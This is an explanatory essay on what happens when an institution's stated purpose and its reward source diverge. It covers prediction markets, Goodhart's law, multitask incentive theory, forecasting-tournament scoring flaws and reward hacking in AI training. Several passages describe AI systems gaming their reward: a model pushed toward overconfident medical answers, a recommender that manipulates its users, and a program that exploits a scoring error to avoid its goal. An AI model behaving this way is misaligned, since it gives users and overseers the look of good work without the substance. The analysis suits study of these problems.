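# When a System's Stated Purpose and Its Reward Source Come Apart

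## What it means for a purpose and a reward source to come apart

Many institutions that promise people knowledge or honest help make their money from something else. Newspapers sell advertising space, and social networks sell advertisers access to their users. This often works well enough, but sometimes an institution would have to make one decision to earn money and a different one to keep its promise. Researchers in economics, management and AI have studied what happens in those cases.

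Kalshi, an American prediction market, is a current example. People there trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 62 cents can serve as a forecast of 62%. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has called prediction markets "the quintessential truth machines", according to the gambling news site InGame. In *Prediction Markets and the Public Interest*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion from July 2026, the company's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, described its election markets as increasingly "a source of truth". But *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million* (O'Boyle, 2026) applied the exchange's fee formula to its trading data and found that sports accounted for 89% of the fees.

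Mansour and DeNault describe the exchange's *stated purpose*, which is what an institution says it is for and the standard by which it asks others to judge it. Its *reward source* is whatever keeps it going or shapes its behaviour, in this case the fee on each trade. Elsewhere it may be attention, points, or the signal that developers use to train an AI model. Since purposes are hard to quantify, institutions usually count and reward something related, called a *measure* or proxy, such as a forecaster's score or the minutes of video that people watch. The *participants* are the people who act inside the system, such as traders, forecasters, users and advertisers. *The split* occurs when serving the reward source and serving the stated purpose require different actions.

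Whether a system's purpose and its reward source diverge depends on which purpose is stated, and operators may state several. In *What Are Prediction Markets For?*, the fintech writer Alex Johnson observed that the operators of these markets talk about truth when they are raising capital and about a better form of gambling when they are defending their sports contracts. They present the same markets to financial regulators as tools for hedging, which means taking a position that pays out when something bad happens, as insurance does. Johnson finds each claim defensible but the combination incoherent. If Kalshi exists to offer a fairer bet on tonight's game, its sports fees are consistent with its purpose.

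### Three handovers

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a chain of goals behind websites where people compete to forecast world events, which helps show where purpose and reward can diverge. Society, which has its own goals, creates a forecasting system to obtain accurate probabilities. The people who run the system can only award points for something they can compute, so they choose a formula to stand in for "accurate probabilities". The forecasters then pursue whatever reward they personally care about, which may or may not be the points.

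A gap can open at every handover. Sempere and Lawsen use Ebola to illustrate the gap between society and the institution. Society wants fewer deaths and the forecasting site aims for accuracy, but people respond to forecasts, so the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate. A frightening number may prompt precautions that make it wrong. Between the institution and its formula, a gap can open when the score compares forecasters with one another. Someone who persuades her rivals of a falsehood will look better by comparison, while the site's combined forecast gets worse. Between the formula and the participant, a programming error could lead forecasters to pursue a score that nobody meant to offer. More commonly, the participant wants something the formula doesn't include, such as a cash prize for finishing in the top three, which a bold guess may win more often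 than an honest one.

The remedy depends on which handover has gone wrong, because a better scoring formula won't help if the institution was already aiming at something society did not want. Sempere and Lawsen's chain starts from a platform whose only goal is accuracy, but a platform that has to pay staff also needs revenue, which gives its managers a second goal. Kalshi's managers may sincerely want good forecasts of elections and inflation, but they also need trades, so their aims can diverge from society's before anyone writes a scoring formula.

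### Rewards for people and rewards for models

AI researchers use the word "reward" in a technical sense. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable.

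The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant, so the developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, and each answer gets a score. The score may come from a person's rating, from a second model that predicts such ratings (a *reward model*), or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the process repeats.

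In symbols, let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the score of that answer. Leaving refinements aside, training looks for the weights that maximise the average score:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(y | x).

Truth and helpfulness affect this expression only through r. Suppose a model answers a medical question confidently half the time and cautiously the other half, and caution is the right response. If raters give the confident answers 7 points on average and the cautious ones 6, training will push the model towards confidence, although no one at the company asked for that.

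"Reward source" can therefore refer to a company's revenue or a model's score. The two are connected because the company decides what earns a high score. Society wants honest help, a company offers to supply it, its engineers choose a scoring scheme, and the model ends up with whatever habits scored well. This is the same chain that Sempere and Lawsen describe, with a model in place of the forecaster.

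The comparison is inexact at that final step. An employee arrives with her own aims and knows what her employer pays for. She can take the money and still do the job properly, or she can quit. A model has no aims before training, because training produces its dispositions, and the score is a number that an algorithm uses, not income the model receives. Staff may return to their old ways when a bonus scheme ends, but a model keeps the habits that the scores left in it after training ends. Sempere and Lawsen make a similar reservation, noting that forecasting sites do not train people from scratch and that human forecasters are "merely repurposed or incentivized".

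People respond to incentives in ways that look more like training than one might expect. Drawing on Lagerros's essay *Unconscious Economics*, Sempere and Lawsen say that a bad incentive can work through conscious choice, selection, or learning. Selection occurs when the forecasters who happen to behave as the scoring formula rewards rise to the top. Learning occurs when people take a flawed score as accurate feedback on their forecasting. Neither requires anyone to have noticed the incentive.

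### Kerr, Goodhart and Beer

Management researchers have been familiar with the problem since 1975, when Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their research. Kerr advised organisations to align rewards with the behaviour they want. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the later research on accounting and management control interpreted this advice too narrowly. It concentrated on incentive pay, as though measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to produce it, and neglected the other ways companies influence their staff.

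Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a little too strong because it drops "tends to". Goodhart's point is more awkward than Kerr's because the measure may have been good at first, whereas Kerr's university rewarded the wrong thing from the start. A school's exam results can reflect what its pupils know until its funding depends on them and the teachers start drilling for the exam.

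Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, went further than either. His maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does, and he saw no point in saying a system has a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends the maxim as a working assumption that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are the ones its design was meant to give. On this view, Kalshi's purpose is mostly sports betting, regardless of how Mansour describes it.

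Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to the maxim in April 2025 with several counterexamples. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. The New York bus system emits four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving New Yorkers around. If the maxim were true, no system could fail at its purpose or have unintended consequences.

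Many readers replied that the maxim, abbreviated POSIWID, was only meant as a milder claim, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but said the cause may just as well be a hard problem, a trade-off, or special interests distorting the system, and that one has to look closely at the case to find out. He added that a purpose can be informative even when an organisation fails at it. Someone who knows that Iran's intelligence service is trying to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme will expect it to question the security staff, whereas its record of failure alone would give them no idea what it might do next.

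Alexander has the stronger argument, but Beer's maxim is still modestly useful as a prompt to ask what keeps a persistent failure in place. One reader, Aashish Reddy, suggested that the maxim fits best when bad outcomes come from how people set up incentives rather than from real-world limits. Alexander replied that ordinary language already covers this case, since we can say that a system has one goal but perverse incentives produce a different effect. Having separate words for purpose and reward source also lets us say that the two differ, which is impossible under Beer's definition.

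### Neither lying nor failing

A system's stated purpose and its reward source can diverge without anyone being dishonest. A founder who doesn't care about forecasts and talks about truth only to win over a regulator is lying, but another founder may believe every word and list football games because the fees cover the salaries. Their exchanges could end up listing much the same contracts. Participants may also follow the reward without intending to. Sempere and Lawsen saw forecasts on one question lean in the direction that a flawed scoring formula rewarded, and they doubted that the forecasters had consciously chosen this, though a single question is weak evidence.

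Ordinary failure is also different. Alexander's hospital would cure more patients if its doctors knew how, and it would lose nothing by doing so. But a hospital that earns a fee for every operation makes less money when it gives the best care to a patient who would do better without surgery. We can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the institution would lose by taking the action that best serves its purpose.

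Every institution needs income, so the existence of a fee or an advertisement proves very little about whether its purpose and its reward source have diverged. It is also not enough that an organisation's income depends on the problem it is supposed to solve. Some of Alexander's readers argued that an agency set on ending homelessness or drug abuse acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander replied by asking whether abolishing the fire department would lead to fewer fires. Firefighters may well have such an incentive, but professional conscience and the visibility of a burning house can keep it from determining what they do.

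At Kalshi, too, income and purpose can favor the same decisions much of the time. DeNault stressed in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the company, unlike a bookmaker, does not profit when its customers lose. Mick Mulvaney, the former White House chief of staff who now campaigns against sports contracts on these exchanges, conceded this but insisted that a bet on the Yankees is still a bet. An exchange funded by trading fees gains nothing directly from a wrong price, and a busy election market may both earn good money and produce a good forecast. Income and purpose conflict when the exchange's managers must choose between a question that many people want to bet on and one whose answer would be more useful to know.

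## How paying for one measure draws effort away from the purpose

Suppose an ad-funded newspaper pays its reporters a bonus based on how many people open their articles. The editors also want the articles to be accurate, but clicks are much easier to measure than accuracy. Economists call this a multitasking problem, because one person has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them.

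The standard analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, but critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what was on the test. The paper's model shows when the critics are right.

### A reporter with two tasks

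A simplified version of the model fits the newspaper. A reporter decides how much effort, a, to put into accuracy and how much, b, to put into attracting clicks. She chooses the amounts that make this expression as large as possible:

m·a + β·b − (a² + b²)/2 − k·a·b

Here m is how much she cares about accuracy for its own sake, and β is the bonus for each unit of effort on clicks. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which rises faster the harder she works. The last term describes how the two tasks interact. If k is positive, they compete, perhaps because time spent on the headline leaves less time for phoning sources.

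The reporter does best by adding effort of each kind until a little more would cost her as much as it brings. For accuracy that gives a = m − k·b, and for clicks b = β − k·a. Combining the two gives

a = (m − kβ)/(1 − k²),

as long as neither effort is zero.

Let m = 1 and k = 0.5. With no bonus, she puts one unit of effort into accuracy and none into clicks. Bonuses up to 0.5 have no effect, because they are too small to make chasing clicks worth the effort. A bonus of 1 cuts her accuracy effort to 2/3, a bonus of 1.5 cuts it to 1/3, and at 2 she stops checking facts.

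Other values of k give very different results:

| Bonus (β) | Accuracy effort if the tasks compete (k = 0.5) | If they are independent (k = 0) | If they help each other (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8/3 |

A reporter might have to learn a subject thoroughly before she can write anything that people want to read. That knowledge also makes it easier to get the facts right, so a bonus for clicks would make her more accurate. Paying for clicks reduces accuracy only when the effort to attract readers competes with the effort to get the facts right.

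The reporter cares about accuracy equally in every row, since m is always 1. She gives up accuracy only because something else now pays better. If the tasks compete and m is zero, she puts no effort into accuracy even without a bonus, so there is none to lose. The loss therefore falls on work that people were doing without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that earlier models usually assumed people do no work unless an employer pays them for it, which does little harm with one task but matters a great deal with two.

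### Why a fixed wage can be best

Economists had long wondered why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. One explanation was that workers dislike having their income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation applies even to workers who don't mind that risk.

Suppose the tasks compete, and the newspaper values each unit of accuracy effort at 3 and each unit of click effort at 1. Without a bonus, it gets work worth 3. A bonus of 1 lowers that value to about 2.7, and a bonus of 2 lowers it to 2, even before subtracting the bonus payment, so the newspaper should offer a flat salary. If the two values are reversed, a bonus of 2 raises the value of her work from 1 to 6 and costs the newspaper 4, so it is worth paying. A publisher that depends on advertising may value clicks more than accuracy, whatever it tells its readers.

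Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, and he can move his effort freely between finishing on time and the qualities the owner can't measure. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes him put all his effort into finishing on time. With a fixed fee he has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so he will divide his effort as the owner asks.

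An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. If nobody can measure how well a task is done, as may happen with accuracy, only the second option is available. Employers can also assign the tasks to different workers. A newspaper might pay its headline writers a bonus and its fact-checkers a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated, because the same worker controls both the speed of a job and the care that goes into it.

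### Measures that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad things can get when a powerful system pursues a measure that omits part of what people value. It describes the world by a list of attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. The machine's instructions mention only some of these attributes. All of the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another.

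Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the instructions omit is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a measured one, so it would not have settled.

A recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos to show people, illustrates the model. Its designers value the sum of four numbers, which represent advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible sum is 20, reached when each number is 5.

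Suppose such a system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of roughly 17.6. Its instructions mention only revenue and engagement quality. As it shifts resources evenly towards those two, the total rises to 20, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Someone who checked the system only while the total was rising would conclude that the measure worked well.

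The second theorem is that pursuing an incomplete measure for long enough can push people's welfare below any given level. This requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough to do that much damage. In the recommender example, the loss stops at 14.1 because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. The theorem also requires that going too far in any direction eventually leads to something impossible or undesirable. This is usually true if each attribute matters less, relative to the resources needed to increase it, the more of it people already have.

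Without this second condition, ignoring an attribute may do no harm. If a unit of revenue were always worth twice as much as a unit of diversity and took the same resources to produce, trading diversity for revenue would always be an improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that a higher score is a real improvement. This is hard in practice because the list of attributes to hold constant is long and unwritten. The other is to keep revising the measure so that it always covers what currently matters most. They prove that this can guarantee progress if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy something valuable for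 a trivial gain in its score.

These theorems concern a machine that optimizes its measure as far as possible. They don't establish how soon the decline begins, and an institution that pursues its measure half-heartedly might never reach that point.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They conclude that a trained AI model will always put too little effort into the qualities that its scoring leaves out, whatever the training method. But they assume that the AI model has a fixed budget of effort, so effort spent on one quality is always taken from the others. They acknowledge that the problem shrinks when the same effort improves both a measured and an unmeasured quality, as careful reasoning might, though they expect some of it to remain.

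Their argument about AI agents, which are models that act by using tools such as a browser or a code editor, is more useful. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and many pairs can go wrong in ways that neither tool would alone. Few developers can expand their testing that quickly, so they check a smaller share of what the agent does.

A measure can also fail by giving something slightly too much weight, even if it leaves nothing out. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a program earns M points for reaching a goal, and an intermediate stage is useful only for getting there. Suppose the scoring rule mistakenly awards M/20 points for every time step spent at the intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the program has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average score. It therefore scores higher by staying at the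 intermediate stage and never reaching the goal.

### Deliberate response, selection and training

The reporter knows about her bonus and responds to it deliberately. Sempere and Lawsen note that incentives can also work unnoticed, a point they take from Lagerros's essay *Unconscious Economics*. In one of its examples, a company's sales staff earn commission but lose nothing when customers complain. Some exaggerate deliberately to earn more. Others are pushy by nature, and because they sell more, they gain influence and introduce policies that seem reasonable to people like them. Their more scrupulous colleagues try tactics they feel comfortable with, notice which earn praise and money, and gradually become pushier too.

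The naturally pushy staff rise by *selection*, which changes who is present and who has influence without changing any individual. Selection also works on products and companies. If companies that exaggerate start with a tenth of a market and grow by 20% a year while their honest competitors stay the same size, they will have 41% of the market after ten years, although no company has changed its behaviour. Hiring can have a similar effect. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay from October 2025, argues that an AI company could follow its financial interests against the wishes of nearly everyone who works there, for example by hiring people whose beliefs happen to suit it.

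The scrupulous colleagues change through *training*, in which feedback changes the individual. Lagerros calls this unconscious reinforcement. AI models, such as the one whose raters preferred confident medical answers, are the clearest example.

Raymond Douglas's essay *Optimisation* (2026) builds on Lagerros and distinguishes behaviour that someone plans from behaviour that a process selects. Douglas argues that people tend to see intentions everywhere, so they blame a planner for results that nobody planned. He counts AI training as a selective process. Some readers objected that the usual training algorithm has no population of candidates to choose from, while others replied that it chooses among possible small changes to the weights. Whichever side is right, it is useful to distinguish a process that replaces individuals from one that changes them, because the remedies are different.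 For example, retraining a pushy salesman won't help much if the company keeps promoting people like him.

The training method can matter as much as the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs that can score well either by predicting their users better or by changing which users they have and what those users want. In their simulated recommender system, meta-learning, in which one training process adjusts another, could lead a program to improve its score by changing its users. The incentive was already there, but it affected the program's behaviour only when the training method let the program exploit it.

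### Showing that the reward is the cause

A bad incentive and a bad result often occur together without one causing the other. Kalshi earns most of its fees from sports, but that may be because its customers like sports, and an exchange without fees might list just as many games. A recommender system may show people junk because advertisers pay for clicks, or because people impulsively click on things they would rather not see.

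The best evidence comes from changing the reward while keeping everything else the same, as researchers did when they changed who paid pollution auditors in India. Researchers also need a way to assess whether the purpose is being achieved that doesn't depend on the paid measure. Ideally the participants won't know about this assessment, because people who expect an inspection may be careful for that reason alone.

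*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes such an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Their managers counted each person's output but inspected no more than 5% of the products and didn't record who had made the defective ones.

After a period of normal work, the researchers randomly chose half the workers to receive a bonus for exceeding an hourly production target. The other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Throughout the experiment, inspectors secretly checked every product and recorded who had made it.

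The encouraging letter alone raised output by 9.4% over normal levels, and the bonus raised it by 25.6%. The money therefore accounted for about 16 percentage points of the increase, and a study without the letters would have overstated its effect. The defect rate was 72.4% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. This is a relative increase, so its practical importance depends on how common defects were to begin with.

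The results also depended on how the factories normally paid their workers. Among workers on an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and nearly doubled the defect rate. Among workers already paid by the piece, it raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant increase in the defect rate. These workers were probably working near their limit, so the bonus had little effect on how they divided their effort.

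Other studies have often found smaller losses of quality or none, according to Hong and colleagues' review. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the results that earned the bonus without harming other results. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that piece rates could raise both quantity and quality. Their explanation is that workers are unsure how closely their employer can monitor them, and take piece rates as a sign that the employer monitors them well.

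Hong and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies found little harm because workers knew their employers could see the quality of their work. An experiment at an academic journal supports this. When the journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they submitted their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their comments to the papers' authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter. Paying for a measure therefore seems to do the most harm when the payer can't observe the rest of the work, which is common when people buy information because they can't check it themselves.

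The factory experiment can also rule out selection, because the same people worked under both schemes within about three days. To detect selection, researchers would have to follow who joins, who leaves and which products survive over a longer period. With AI models, researchers can train two copies of the same model with different rewards and compare the results. Krueger and colleagues' findings suggest repeating the comparison with more than one training method.

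When nobody can run an experiment, a change in an exchange's fees or in what a website pays for can still provide evidence that payment affects behaviour. The evidence is stronger if behaviour changes after the payment does, if it changes most where the payment changed most, and if similar institutions that kept their old rules show no such change. Removing a reward is a less reliable test, because a trained model continues to behave as it was trained to, and people who were promoted partly because of a bonus may stay in their jobs after it ends.

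## Forecasting tournaments: what scores and prizes do to forecasts

People who enter forecasting tournaments assign probabilities to events, such as a prime minister leaving office by April, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two of the best-known public sites, don't rely on trading fees. Participants mostly compete for points, a place on a leaderboard or a share of a modest cash prize. Good Judgment, the company that runs Good Judgment Open, also draws on its top 2% of forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters, and some people compete for that title.

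The stated purpose of a forecasting tournament is accuracy, which the organisers can measure once the outcomes are known. The problems come from how they turn accuracy into a score and the score into a reward.

### A score that makes honesty pay

The most familiar measure is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true chance is q expects a score of

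q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a higher score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. On whether a fair die will land on six, an honest 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while 5% earns 0.80. Metaculus itself uses a logarithmic score, which is proper and penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

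These guarantees apply to someone who wants the best expected score on a question she has already decided to answer. In a tournament, people choose their questions and want to beat one another. The organisers also have to combine forecasts made at different times, and Good Judgment Open made a mistake in how it did this.

### How 10% becomes 74%

Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, then multiplied that average by the share of that time in which she had an active forecast. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the site calculated both the average and the share over the shorter period. The first few days therefore counted for far more if the answer was yes than if it was no.

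Sempere and Lawsen work through a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves no after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and then, knowing that the event can no longer happen, reports zero. If the answer is yes, her score is (1 − p)². If it is no, her early forecast covers only two weeks out of 52. Her expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

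This is lowest when 0.1(1 − p) = 0.0346p, which gives p = 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. She believes 10% and does best to report 74%. If the event had a 1% chance and could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the same reasoning would lead her to report about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, an arithmetic slip.)

Many real questions, such as those about a resignation or a peace deal, can also close early only if the event happens. The site can fix this by weighting each day by the question's scheduled length, even if the question closes early. A yes after two weeks then also counts for 2/52 of a full score, and the best report is again 10%. Metaculus already did this, although the small scores for correct early forecasts puzzled new users.

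Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw and had raised it during the tournament that made the company well known, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, sponsored that tournament. Good Judgment also said that the superforecasters' in-house platform used a proper scoring rule.

This raises a question about the superforecasters' reputation. The Good Judgment team won the IARPA tournament partly by *extremizing*, which means pushing a group's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, and the flawed score could reward this even when it makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open, and no chance afterwards. Reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the flawed score by about 11% but would worsen an ordinary Brier score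 by about 9%.

Sempere and Lawsen still think the team would have won. By Good Judgment's account, its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's, and they argue that an illegitimate advantage of 10% or 20% couldn't explain a lead that large. They are less sure about the finding that extremizing helps, because people searching hard for the best way to combine forecasts would probably have found tricks that exploited the score. They guess that the effect was small.

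### Playing for first place

A proper score no longer rewards honesty when only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. One believes an event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she also says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Saying 91% instead makes her the winner if the event happens, so by her own estimate it raises her chance of the prize from 20% to 80%, even though it worsens her expected Brier score.

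In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

Sempere and Lawsen estimated the effect in a simulated contest of five questions about quantities, where each forecast is a curve with a centre and a spread. One entrant knows the true curve for every question, and her 30 rivals are less accurate. When she reports the truth, she finishes in the top three 13.46% of the time, not far above the 9.7% she would get if the top three were drawn at random. If she distorts one answer, her chance rises to 16.2%, and if she distorts two, it rises to 17.3%. Each simulated result comes from 5,000 contests, which is enough to show that distortion helps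 her, though the difference between distorting one answer and two could be random.

In their simulation of ten yes-or-no questions, honest experts reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled. The experts who reached it most often changed the forecast they had closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. This worsened their scores on average but made them more variable, which helped because finishing near the top of a large field requires an unusually good score.

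The standard reply is that luck evens out over many questions. Sempere and Lawsen partly agree, having found that forecasters gained much less from distorting a single answer once a simulated contest had roughly ten questions. But in another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the perfect predictor reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some forecasters whose estimates were randomly off-centre did so about 15% of the time. How many questions are enough depends on the number of entrants and prizes.

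Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that the reply is wrong in general. In their counterexample, one forecaster is far better than the rest. Suppose she knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% throughout. If she reports 90%, she beats them as long as more than 70% of the events go as expected. If she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60% to do so. With 32 events, she would lose about one contest in 1,200 by reporting 90%, and fewer than one in 100,000 by reporting 70%. Hedging improves her chance of winning only slightly, but it gives the organisers a forecast of 70% for events she knows to be 90% likely, and adding more events doesn't remove her incentive to hedge.

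Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will report close to what they believe if each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's answers well. The researchers expect the temptation to exaggerate to return when there are several good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard, because people distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

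How much harm exaggerated forecasts do depends on what the contest is for. They may not matter to a company that wants to hire the winner, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that the best forecaster usually still wins a long contest. They should matter more to a government that wants to use the probabilities, though even then exaggeration can sometimes help. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, presumably because simple averaging makes the combined forecast too cautious. They add that better methods of combining forecasts are more accurate than simple averages and can use honest reports.

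### Choosing questions, copying the crowd and keeping quiet

A forecaster can report her true beliefs on every question she answers and still help the site less than she could, because she skips the uncertain ones. Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier score, where lower is better, and hers is 0.16. On a question whose true probability is q, the best score she can expect is q(1 − q), which exceeds 0.16 whenever q is between 20% and 80%. To protect her average, she should skip all such questions, even if she knows the probability exactly. If she believes the chance is 45%, an honest forecast will worsen her average whatever happens, because it will score about 0.2 at best. Uncertain questions are often the ones on which people most want help.

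Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same question adjusts for differences in difficulty, but it lowers a forecaster's average advantage when she answers questions the crowd already has nearly right. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows it is impossible, her forecast scores only slightly better than the crowd's.

Sites can avoid this by adding up the advantages instead of averaging them, but then forecasters can gain by copying. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, enters their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the copier scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Either way, the copier's score is 0.04 better than their average. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, estimated that someone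 who copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. At least one forecaster in the top ten had done worse than the crowd on average per question.

A newcomer does no harm by copying the crowd's forecast and adjusting it a little. But people who copy hundreds of forecasts rarely return to update them, so their old numbers keep the average from moving when news arrives.

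Rivalry also discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning, since a good explanation helps others catch up. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, while the other had commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share".

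The low rates fit that explanation but don't establish it. Writing takes time, and anyone who reaches the top by answering many questions will leave most of them without comment, even with no rivals to worry about. Comparing the same people in tournaments with and without prizes would give better evidence. One forecaster's testimony is direct evidence, but it comes from only one person. Selection could also produce silence among top forecasters without anyone choosing it, because those who share their thinking would fall behind those who don't.

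A forecaster could go further and mislead her rivals, or open extra accounts to make bad forecasts so that her own look better. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider deliberate misinformation an urgent problem in tournaments, which were small and fairly friendly. Their cautionary example came from PredictIt, where people bet real money on politics. In July 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll putting the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald, who investigated, thought the main motive was probably to troll the press, with profit second.

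### What the sites have changed

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points, which had heavily rewarded copying, with two new scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. The Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question, so the Peer scores on each question add up to zero. Metaculus deliberately kept a score that people can raise by forecasting more, partly for newcomers. It now hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions, which makes early copying harder. Copying can still earn points later, because the crowd's Peer score is usually positive.

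Metaculus also dropped a 50% bonus for a forecaster's final prediction on a question because it decided that scoring without the bonus gave people a better reason to be accurate throughout.

Since March 2024, each forecaster has received a share of the prize money proportional to the square of her total Peer score, or nothing if the total is negative. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that shares proportional to the plain total would have spread the money too thinly to reward excellence, while the old exponential formula concentrated it too heavily. Across past tournaments, the old formula gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the money; squaring Peer scores would have given her 21%. The top ten's combined share would have risen from 61% to 73%. Questions that everyone finds easy no longer affect the payouts, because nobody gains on anybody else.

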